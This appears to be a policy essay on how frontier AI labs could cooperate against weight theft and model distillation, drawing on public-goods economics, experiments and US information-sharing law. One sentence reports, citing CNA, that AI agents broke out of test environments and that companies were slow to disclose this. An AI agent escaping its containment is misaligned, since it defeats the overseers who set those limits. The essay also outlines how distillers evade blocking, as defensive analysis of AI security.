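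A single lab can also detect some distillers on its own. Anthropic said it had traced each of the three campaigns with high confidence, mostly from its own data, and that industry partners had confirmed its findings in some cases. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. Any competent lab may be able to see campaigns that large. DeepSeek's exchanges made up less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported, and the agencies say DeepSeek drew on at least four companies' models, so pooled evidence would probably add more in a case like that. Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse in general had had "mixed success".

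Late discovery is also less harmful with distillation than with a theft of weights. If the labs stop a distiller halfway, they deny it the other half of the answers it wanted, and they can stop its next attempt too. A warning can therefore help even the lab that the distiller targeted first.

Speed still matters, because distillers adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The agencies describe distillers whose systems automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. A monthly list of suspicious accounts would be of little use against them.

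Each company also still has to do its own blocking. If A bans a distiller and B does not, the distiller can send more of its questions to B, just as an attacker may turn to C when B improves its defences. How much this helps the distiller depends on whether it can learn the same things from B's model. The agencies say that distillers try to copy the best features of each model, so a distiller banned by A would still lose something. Blocking is then a weaker-link good, in which the most lenient lab matters most but the others' efforts also count.

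The agencies recommend a response that may slow this switching: instead of banning suspected distillers, a lab can quietly give them less useful answers or send their questions to a weaker model. A distiller who doesn't notice has no reason to go elsewhere. But the advisory also describes distillers who test the quality of answers to detect this, and a lab that wrongly suspects an honest customer will give them worse service. A lab is much less likely to make that mistake when it is 91% sure a customer is a distiller than when it is 9% sure, so even a lab that responds alone needs the others' evidence. In the example, if C doesn't share its observations, A and B are only 50% sure.

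## Why a lab may keep a discovery to itself, and the channels meant to change that

In the distillation example, A and B needed C's observations, but C may have good reasons to withhold them. A group of labs can therefore lack warnings either because they spend too little on detection or because one of them detects a campaign and tells nobody.

Spending more on detection does little to help other labs if the lab that discovers a campaign often keeps it to itself. In the example with stakes of 20, 10 and 2, lab A had a 0.95 chance of discovering a campaign, and the best level for the three labs was 0.969. If A shares what it finds only 60% of the time, lab B has a 0.57 chance of hearing about a campaign. Raising A's detection to the best level would increase that chance to 0.58, while persuading A to share 80% of the time would increase it to 0.76.

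If B expects no warnings, it has reason to build its own detector, which in the earlier example gave a 0.90 chance of discovery. If it expects A to warn it, it builds nothing, and it is worst off if A then keeps quiet. A promise to share can therefore do more harm than no promise if others believe it and A breaks it.

### What a warning costs the lab that sends it

A lab that warns other labs about an intruder may have to admit that the intruder got in. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites a 2002 report in which IT executives worried more about losing consumers' trust after a breach than about the direct financial losses. An admission can also bring lawsuits and questions from regulators. Companies have also feared that anything they tell the government could become public through a freedom of information request.

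The body that collects the warnings may leak them. In January 2003, the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing its findings to third parties, including potential competitors. NGSS then cut its ties with CERT. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

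A leak could also alert the attacker. An intruder who learns that A has identified the network addresses used in the attack can replace them before B loads the list, and A loses its chance to watch what the intruder does next. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 2% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty.

Sharing can also help rivals, since B no longer has to pay to find the same attacker. A might even profit if B is breached, because some of the sales a firm loses after a breach would go to its competitor (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003, *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*).

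Many companies have kept security incidents to themselves. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after an incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC (an information sharing and analysis center, through which firms in one sector exchange threat information). That survey is old, but CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies have recently often taken weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents. These were accidents with the companies' own systems, and investigating them may have taken time, but a lab that has let in a spy would have similar reasons for delay.

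### What the lab gets back

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies notify law enforcement hoping to get justice and recover some of their losses, and they notify other companies hoping that more sharing will improve security. Much of the benefit of notifying other companies goes to those companies. The sender may still gain if its customers see the report as a sign of good security, or if attackers are less willing to attack firms that warn one another.

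A frontier lab has a more direct reason to warn its competitors if it would suffer from a theft at any of them. Suppose A discovers a campaign with a 0.6 chance of stealing C's weights, and C has a 0.1 chance of receiving a warning in time and acting on it properly. Warning C reduces the chance of theft by 0.06. If A would lose its full stake of 20 in that theft, the warning is worth 1.2 to A.

If A would lose 1.5 by disclosing, it keeps quiet, even though the warning is worth 1.9 to the three labs together, and 7.9 if the theft would also do outside harm of 100. Rivalry further weakens A's incentive to disclose. If A would gain business worth 10 after a theft at C, the warning is worth only 0.6 to A.

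But if C had a 0.35 chance of receiving and applying the warning, sending it would be worth 4.2 to A (without the extra business), and A would share. Helping the weakest lab use warnings can therefore make the strongest lab more willing to send them.

### When sharing replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon and colleagues ask what happens to security budgets when firms share. They model two firms that each guard their own data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and would lose L₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns, which gives firm 1 the benefit of θ₂x₂. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

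P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

Here P₁ is the chance of a breach at firm 1.

At first, the firms cannot choose how much to share, and a partner's shared spending fully replaces a firm's own. Suppose each firm would spend 10 by itself and must share half of what it learns. Firm 1 then spends 10 − 0.5x₂, where x₂ is firm 2's spending. Firm 2 responds to firm 1 in the same way, and both settle at 6.67. Sharing cuts both budgets by a third but leaves each firm's protection at 10, of which 3.33 comes from its partner.

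If shared information is not a perfect replacement, security can improve. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach is

P₁ = 1 / ((x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1))

With a potential loss of 100, a firm by itself spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If both firms share everything, each spends only 3.64, yet the chance of a breach falls to 4.6%.

Sharing information can also make security worse. In another example, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose, but this calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If a breach would do much more than ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the firm, the extra risk could outweigh the saving, and a theft of model weights might well do that much harm.

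Even when sharing improves security, the firms spend too little. In the example where each spends 3.64, both would be better off spending 4.85, which would lower the chance of a breach to 2.9%. Neither spends that much because each free-rides on the other's spending.

Gordon and colleagues then let the firms choose how much to share before they set their budgets. If each firm is spending 6.67 and firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 still shares half, firm 2 has to spend 10 again. That extra spending raises what firm 1 gets from firm 2 to 5, so firm 1 needs to spend only 5 itself. Firm 2 has the same reason to stop sharing, so Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share without some further incentive, and both go back to spending 10.

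This temptation disappears if firm 2 shares nothing, because firm 1 then loses nothing when firm 2 cuts its budget. By the model's formula, firm 1 does equally well whether or not it shares. A is in this position when it is the only lab with a detector, since B and C have no discoveries to give it. Free riding by B and C is then no reason for A to withhold its discoveries, but in the model A also gains nothing by sharing them, so even a small disadvantage to disclosing them would be enough to keep it silent.

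As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing organisation give each firm a fixed subsidy and charge it for its partner's actual losses. In the full-sharing example, each firm would receive 2.9 and pay 100 if its partner suffered a breach. The charge would make each firm care about its partner's losses as much as its own, and at the best levels of spending and sharing, it would equal the subsidy on average. The organisation would need to verify those losses and know how spending and sharing affect the chance of a breach. It would struggle to do either for stolen weights, especially since the victim might not notice the theft.

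### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers. In their model, two competing firms first decide how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Let t be a firm's security spending and s the fraction of its security information that it shares. The demand for firm 1's product changes by

t₁ − mt₂ + dt₂s₂ − g₁

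Firm 1's spending attracts customers, while firm 2's spending draws some of them away, at a rate m. The third term is the benefit to firm 1 when firm 2 shares, because customers trust firm 1's security more if firm 1 can learn from firm 2. The last term, g₁, is the business firm 1 loses if the information it shares leaks. This loss rises with firm 1's sharing and falls with firm 2's, since a leak about firm 2 may send customers to firm 1.

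Firm 1's sharing directly affects its own demand only through g₁, and that effect lowers demand. Sharing benefits firm 1 indirectly, by raising demand for firm 2's product. Firm 2 then charges more, so firm 1 can raise its own price without losing as many customers.

This reward depends on competition. Suppose that when either firm raises its price by 1, it loses 1 unit of sales and its rival gains b units. In a simplified version where each firm's spending is fixed at 2, d is 1 and the loss from leaks is s², a firm does best to share a fraction s = b/2. It shares 10% when b is 0.2 and 40% when b is 0.8. If the firms do not compete, b is zero and neither shares anything.

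When one firm shares more, the other now shares more and spends more on security, provided that this spending does not take too many customers from the rival. Larger firms share more than smaller ones, because a firm with more sales earns more from the same investment. A firm that commits first also shares and spends more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows the other will follow. In the earlier detection game, by contrast, a lab that moved first could leave the work to someone else.

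The firms still share less than would be best for them jointly, and the shortfall is larger when their customers' interests are counted too. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage firms to coordinate on security but prevent them from using that coordination to agree on prices.

Their result weakens if the cost of security grows with each sale. Shared information then makes it cheaper for the rival to serve each customer, so the rival cuts its prices, and both firms have less reason to share. Guarding the weights probably costs about the same however many customers a lab has, while screening customers' questions for distillation costs more as use grows. A lab could therefore be more reluctant to help its rivals with screening than with protecting weights.

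The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about customers and competition.

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| What shared information changes | The other firm's chance of a breach | Demand for the other firm's product, and its security costs |
| Competition | A breach at one firm does not affect the other | The firms compete on price |
| Direct cost of disclosure | None | Lost customers if the information leaks |
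| Effect on the other firm's spending | It falls or stays the same | It rises, if spending takes few customers from rivals |
| Sharing when each firm decides for itself | None | Some, but too little |

Neither set of assumptions fits weight theft well. Customers may not know or care whether a lab warns its rivals about spies, and if sharing doesn't affect demand, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share nothing either. Gordon and colleagues leave out the harm a theft at one lab could do to the others, which may be a lab's best reason to share. Both papers also treat sharing as a policy a firm sets in advance, whereas a lab that has just found an intruder must decide whether to share a particular warning.

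Labs that deal with each other repeatedly might share discoveries to keep receiving warnings. But it is hard to punish a lab for withholding a discovery that nobody else knows it made.

### What the labs exchange with one another

The main channel among the labs is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

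The companies share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, which include attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and the traces attackers leave. The third is findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

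An attempt to steal weights clearly counts as a threat under the agreement, but a spy getting into a lab's email may not, because the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* limits the agreement to matters "unique to frontier AI". A state attacker might well start with email before moving towards the weights, and a warning at that stage would help other labs most.

The agreement tries to reduce several of the drawbacks of disclosure. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or testing models. The Forum also says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A small membership limits leaks too. But a competitor that learns about A's weaknesses can't easily ignore them when it next bids against A for a customer.

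The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It omits how many warnings they sent, how quickly they arrived and whether one company supplied most of them. The May brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no example of an intrusion that a shared warning stopped. The agreement has therefore produced some sharing, but outsiders can't tell whether it would get an indicator from A to B in time.

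Three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also begun sharing information about distillation by April 2026. Their exchange is a good test of whether rivals will cooperate, since each loses business when someone copies its model cheaply.

Neither arrangement includes xAI, although US agencies list its Grok model among those that distillers have used. xAI may have evidence that would help the others, and it may also miss warnings it needs. The Forum said in February that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. A new member would help detection most if it sees something the six do not, and prevention most if it is the lab least able to protect itself without their warnings.

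### Channels that run through the government

The US government has encouraged information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) since 1998. Nineteen technology companies announced one for their industry in January 2001. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. The AI-ISAC was still in development in February 2026.

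A centre with that purpose would serve many organisations that use AI, only a few of which build frontier models. It could pass a lab's warning to a hospital or a bank, which the Forum's agreement is not designed to do. But a lab might hesitate to tell so many organisations about an intruder who is still inside its network.

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse at the US Treasury, brings companies and government agencies together to find and fix software vulnerabilities quickly. A fix can stay useful after an attacker changes its network addresses, and it can stop other attackers who would have used the same flaw. But Gold Eagle deals with flaws that an attacker might use, not with what a particular attacker is doing, so it would not warn B that a spy who has just broken into A is probably coming for B next.

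Fixing flaws is also a weakest-link problem, since each company has to repair its own systems. Business groups say Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law and would be at risk if the law lapsed, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### What the 2015 Act protects

That law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the federal agency CISA. It covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" among companies and with the government.

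The Act reduces the legal risk of sharing a warning. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies that share information under the Act are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so, and from liability for monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a threat. They keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege, the public cannot obtain the shared material through freedom of information laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state law.

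None of this stops customers from leaving if they hear about a breach, or rivals from benefiting from a warning. The Act also may not protect everything that labs want to exchange. An intruder's network address is plainly a threat indicator, but it is less clear that a pattern of questions suggesting distillation counts as one, and even less clear that a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon does.

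Congress originally passed the Act for ten years and has since renewed it for only months at a time.

| Period | Act in force? |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | No |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | No |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | Yes, after a further extension in September |

The first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. This suggests many companies do not decide week by week whether to share based on whether the Act is in force. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. The February renewal was retroactive. A long lapse with no renewal expected could make company lawyers much more cautious.

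Wiley Rein, a law firm, credits the Act with helping companies and the FBI respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. The firm says their cooperation contained the attackers in the United States and led to warnings for 80 other countries. This response illustrates what sharing can do, though companies might have shared much of this information without the Act.

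The House of Representatives has passed a defence policy bill that includes a longer renewal. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, add a legal definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November 2026 to keep this section in the final bill.

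The Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to do so failed in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, also insists that any long-term renewal include a free-speech provision. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain.

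Congress could extend the Act briefly through a government funding bill, as it did the last three times. But on 20 November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that negotiators were no closer to a deal on funding, which runs out on 11 December. The Act was also still due to expire on 11 December when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on 23 November.

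### Reports to the government

The White House is also working on how AI developers should report incidents. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November 2026, and CNA reported on the meeting based on an administration spokesperson's account. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA did not report the text of the standards, a date for them, or whether developers would have to comply.

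Reporting an incident to the government differs from warning another lab. As the Frontier Model Forum uses the terms, reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, while sharing goes in several directions and can begin with a suspicion. A's report therefore protects B only if the agency that receives it sends B something useful in time to act on it. The Forum points out that an agency that can receive reports cannot necessarily respond to them.

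The Forum also warns that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. Its members have an obvious interest in lighter reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable. In the earlier example, A gained 1.2 from warning C. A would send the warning if doing so cost it 1, but not if the warning also started an official inquiry that cost it another 0.5.

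## What experiments show about behaviour under the two rules

In the models so far, each lab works out its best reply to what the others do. Economists have tested that assumption by having people, usually students, play weakest-link and best-shot games for money.

### Taking turns or choosing at once

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested Hirshleifer's theory by having pairs of players contribute to a public good under each of the three rules. When one player chose first and the other saw the choice before responding, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three. When both players chose at once, in sealed bids, the results showed only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

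For weakest-link goods, this agrees with Varian's argument that the first of two players can safely choose a high effort because the second will match it. In a sealed bid, a player has to guess how much effort the other will make.

Under best shot, the order of play can decide who pays. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, studied a two-player best-shot game played over ten rounds with changing partners. The first unit of the good was worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit was worth 5 cents less than the one before. Each unit cost its buyer 82 cents. A player supplying the good alone does best to buy four units, which cost $3.28 and are worth $3.70 to each player. The buyer gains 42 cents, while the other player gains the full $3.70.

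The first player therefore does best by buying nothing and leaving the second to pay. When both players knew each other's payoffs, the first players had stopped contributing by the last rounds, and the second players paid. It was not obvious beforehand that the second players would accept this, because people in bargaining experiments often refuse lopsided deals even when refusing costs them money. A first player who bought four units out of fairness would just have swapped payoffs with the second and earned the 42 cents.

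In the earlier detection example, lab A could push the job of building a detector onto B by committing first to doing nothing. The experiment suggests that a sense of fairness would not reliably stop A. The players in the experiment were identical, so their total earnings were the same whichever of them paid. For the labs, it matters who builds the detector, because B's would be worse than A's.

### Large groups and pairs

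*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known weakest-link experiment. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes it in detail. Players chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. In each round, a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort.

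Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round, the players learned the lowest effort in their group.

| Group | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| The same people | Nothing | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
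| The same people | 10 cents again | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs drawn from them | 10 cents | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |

Almost all the players chose 7 when effort was free, so they clearly understood the game. Once effort cost something again, it fell faster in the large groups than it had the first time. Players who had just been through both declines still did very well when each had a single, permanent partner. Pairs whose members changed every round showed no clear trend.

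Arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. A player should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will too. With one partner, the player needs to be 50% sure of that person, but in a group of 15, the player needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. Crawford makes the same point more generally, that a small chance of each person slipping adds up to a large chance that somebody will in a large group.

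The same researchers also ran games with groups of nine in which earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Every group settled at its first-round median, high or low, rather than sliding to the bottom. The payoffs differed in other ways too, but one reluctant player can't drag down a median, so the minimum rule was probably largely responsible for the collapses.

### Lifting a group out of low effort

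Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether money can raise effort in a group where it is already at its lowest. They put students in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. Each player chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each player earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they worked, plus a bonus for each hour worked by the group member who worked least. Players received one dollar or one euro for every 500 points.

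For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6. If all four players worked 40 hours, each would earn 240 points, compared with 200 if none worked, but a player who worked 40 hours while someone else did nothing would earn zero. By round 10, at least one person was doing nothing in 45 of the 58 groups.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 for most groups. Of the 38 groups that had a minimum of zero and received a raise, 15 had all four players at 40 hours by round 20, while 11 still had a minimum of zero. Groups that heard the old bonus announced again did not improve.

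The size of the raise did not seem to matter. All four players reached 40 hours in 8 of the 14 stuck groups whose bonus rose to 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 whose bonus rose to 14. Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal that it was time for everyone to try. Groups did better when several members responded by greatly increasing their hours at once.

The gains also tended to persist after the bonus was cut. The experimenters reduced it for 19 groups after ten rounds at 14, and 10 of these groups had the same minimum nearly ten rounds later. The average minimum rose when the bonus fell to 10. When the bonus fell back to 6, the average minimum dropped sharply but stayed above its original level.

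This last result applies only partly to labs with unequal stakes. In the experiment, 40 hours was a Nash equilibrium even at the lowest bonus, so a player in a successful group had nothing to gain by cutting back alone. In the earlier prevention example, lab C's preferred effort was 0.69. If a temporary payment moved all three labs from 0.2 to 0.69, they might well stay there after it ended. If the payment raised C's effort to 2.37, the best level for the three labs together, C would save money by dropping back to 0.69 once the payment stopped.

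### Seeing who is trying

The players in that experiment could see all four efforts after each round. *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) compared this setup with one in which players saw only the lowest effort. Each condition had 9 or 10 groups of four, which again played 30 rounds.

While the bonus was low, groups that could see everyone's effort behaved like groups that could not. When the bonus rose from 6 to 10 in round 11, many players in both kinds of group began to work harder. The average minimum effort kept rising in the groups that could see everyone's effort, but stopped rising after one round in the others.

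The difference came mostly from the players who had been working harder than the group's minimum. They tended to cut back in both conditions, but by 75% more when they could see only the minimum. A player who works 40 hours and then learns that the minimum is still zero cannot tell whether one of the other three players worked zero hours or all of them did. It may be worth waiting for one person to work more, but probably not for three.

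Seeing everyone's effort did not always help. In some of van Huyck and colleagues' sessions, players in groups of 14 to 16 saw how much effort each member had chosen, and Crawford reports that this seems to have made little difference. In a group that large, there will nearly always be someone whose low effort holds down the minimum. Players in pairs saw only the minimum, but they could work out their partner's effort from it whenever the partner had done less than they had. This may partly explain why fixed pairs did so well.

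Seeing everyone's effort also made no difference to how groups reacted when the bonus fell from 10 to 6. Most groups that had learned to work together kept doing so, whether or not they could see each member's effort. So visibility seems to matter more for raising low effort than for keeping it from falling again.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these games, players knew exactly what each level of effort would bring. A lab does not know how much security it would need to stop a leading state's hackers, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about this. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested how such uncertainty affects groups of ten.

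Each player had 20 tokens. The first ten cost 10 cents each to contribute and the next ten cost 50 cents each. Every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to reach the threshold, and under the total-effort rule, the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high.

The groups played twice, with new members the second time, and players were not told the first result. Before the second round, players told their group how much they planned to contribute and how much they thought the whole group should contribute, but neither statement was binding.

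| Rule | Threshold | Average chance of reaching it without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 15 each | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link | Unknown, from 10 to 20 each | 2% | 15% |
| Total effort | 150 in all | 30% | 60% |
| Total effort | Unknown, from 100 to 200 in all | 37% | 50% |

When they knew the threshold and could make pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than any others. They did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. Even when players knew that it was 14, 15 or 16, the average chance of success was only 46%.

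Average contributions did not fall much when the threshold was uncertain. But 5% of people contributed nothing, whereas everyone contributed at least 10 tokens when the threshold was known. If each person has a 5% chance of contributing nothing, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one such person. For a group of five, the chance is 23%, so a handful of labs would suffer less from this than the students did, though still a good deal.

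The result for total effort is less settled. Carlsson and colleagues found that uncertainty did no significant damage under that rule, but in earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg with a very similar design, success fell from 80% to 7%. This may be because players mostly kept their pledges in the newer study but not in the earlier ones.

I would be careful about treating the weakest-link result as support for a published security standard. The players with a known threshold knew how much effort would save their €15. A standard would give every lab the same number to aim for, and each lab would know what the others are supposed to be doing, but none would know from the standard what will keep a state attacker out. It might improve coordination and still leave all the labs too weak.

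There is less evidence from games about security itself. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang ran a small pilot with a generalised weakest-link game in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*. They reported that players tried out different settings, rarely settled on a fixed choice and had difficulty working out what each setting did. Professional security teams presumably know their tools better than these players. But a lab that has never noticed a theft faces a similar problem, because it can't easily tell whether its defences worked, nobody tried, or someone succeeded without being seen.

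### From student groups to AI companies

The frontier labs form a group larger than a pair but far smaller than 14. With van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, before choosing the highest effort, a player in a group of six would need to be about 87% sure that each of the others will choose it too. Brandts and Cooper mention an experiment in which groups of three coordinated well. The number of labs therefore does not make the lowest effort inevitable, although each new lab makes coordination a little harder.

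Secrecy is a bigger problem. In the experiments of van Huyck and colleagues and of Brandts and Cooper, even the players with the least information learned their group's lowest effort after every round. Labs lack even that information, since no public audit compares their defences and a victim may not notice a theft. Hirshleifer expected little free riding on weakest-link goods because each person would match the others. In these experiments, pairs mostly matched each other when one player could see the other's choice before replying, or when they kept the same partner. Nine of the ten groups that had a known target and could make pledges also succeeded. Groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest effort, although every member had the same stake and would have earned more at the highest, and seeing everyone's effort seems to have made little difference. In groups of four, which are closer to the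 number of labs, seeing everyone's effort made it easier to recover from low effort, though some groups still failed. Hirshleifer's optimism should therefore apply much less to labs that hide their security from one another.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with these results. Brandts and Cooper describe how Continental Airlines recovered in the mid-1990s after it introduced a company-wide bonus for on-time arrivals. One late flight can delay others, so workers needed to know that colleagues elsewhere would also try harder. Continental had a single management that could pay everyone, and anyone could see whether the planes were on time.

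Unequal stakes make the labs' position worse in one way, because C limits how high the group's effort can go, but they may make it easier to get started. Suppose A, B and C are all at an effort of 0.2 and each is considering a move to 0.69, which would take 0.49 more effort. If all three move, the extra protection is worth 6.4 to A and 0.64 to C, in the same units as effort. A should therefore move even if it sees only an 8% chance that the others will follow, whereas C needs to be 77% sure. This lets A be the patient leader that Brandts and Cooper's groups needed, but that will not help if C cannot see what A has done.

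The weakest-link experiments also had no thief. The experimenter applied the minimum rule, so players didn't have to worry about who saw their efforts and could only gain from seeing more. A real attacker chooses a target. If AI labs show one another their defences and the information leaks, the attacker learns which lab is weakest, so a lab with poor security has a good reason to hide its defences even from its allies.

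## Where mandates should fall and where public money should go

Unlike the other labs, a government can order a lab to improve its security, inspect defences the lab hides from its competitors, and pay for the work. Under the weakest-link rule, a government that wants to prevent theft should use these powers first on lab C, whose low effort limits the protection of all three labs.

### What lifting the weakest lab is worth

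Labs A, B and C have stakes of 20, 10 and 2. Without help, the best they can reach is C's preferred effort of ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose the government gets C to raise its effort to B's preferred level of ln 10, about 2.30. A and B are willing to match that, so the chance of no theft can rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

| Lab | Payoff at 0.69 | Payoff at 2.30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.31 | 15.70 | +6.39 |
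| B | 4.31 | 6.70 | +2.39 |
| C | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| Total | 13.92 | 21.89 | +7.97 |

C loses because the extra effort costs it 1.61 and it values the extra protection at only 0.80. The total is within 0.01 of the best these three labs could achieve. If a theft would also do 100 in harm to people outside the labs, those people gain another 40.

Spending the money on A's prevention alone would leave the chance of no theft at 0.50, even though raising A's effort from 0.69 to 3.00 costs 2.30, more than C's improvement does. A government could easily make this mistake, since the strongest lab may also have the best plans for using the money.

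All this assumes that the thief values the three models about equally. If C's weights are worth little to the thief, the government should start with the most attractive target.

### Orders, grants and payments between labs

A security floor is a minimum level of protection that every covered lab must meet. C would save 0.81 by ignoring a floor of 2.30, so its expected penalty must exceed 0.81. If inspectors catch half of violations, the penalty itself must exceed 1.62. The government pays only for inspection, and C pays for the improvement.

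The best floor depends on the harm to outsiders. If that harm is 100, the best floor is about 3.78, which is more effort than even A would choose. Raising the floor from 2.30 to 3.78 makes the labs worse off by 2.0 in total and outsiders better off by 7.7. The labs would therefore have reason to lobby for the lower floor, even though they all know the higher one is better for the public.

A floor that the labs negotiate may change very little. Arce and Sandler point out that most countries that signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, had already met or nearly met the target when they adopted the treaty. If C agrees only to a floor of 0.69, the labs will all comply and nothing will improve.

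A floor also fails if it leaves out even one lab with a comparable model. Suppose a fourth lab has such a model, is in a country with no floor, and makes an effort of 0.69. The thief targets that lab, so the chance of no theft stays at 0.50 even though A, B and C have together spent an extra 4.83 on security. Under a total-effort rule, covering only some of the labs would still bring some benefit.

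The government could help C, for example by lending it security engineers, instead of giving it orders. C needs 1.61 more units of effort. But if the government supplies exactly that much with no conditions, C will stop making any effort itself, because at 1.61 units another unit of protection is worth less to C than it costs. The chance of no theft then rises to 0.80 instead of 0.90.

A grant that covers 80% of whatever C spends on security avoids this. Each unit then costs C only 0.2, so C's preferred effort becomes ln(2/0.2) = ln 10, and the government pays 1.84. The government would have to keep paying, because C, unlike the successful groups in the experiments with temporary bonuses, would gain by cutting back once the money stopped.

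Cheaper security for C may also deter the attacker. Varian briefly considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker keeps pushing and the defender has to make its greatest possible effort. C's ratio is 1/2 without the grant and 1/10 with it, so an attacker with a ratio of 1/5 would give up only if C received the grant. A leading state that badly wants a frontier model might have a ratio far below 1/10, in which case the grant would not be enough to deter it.

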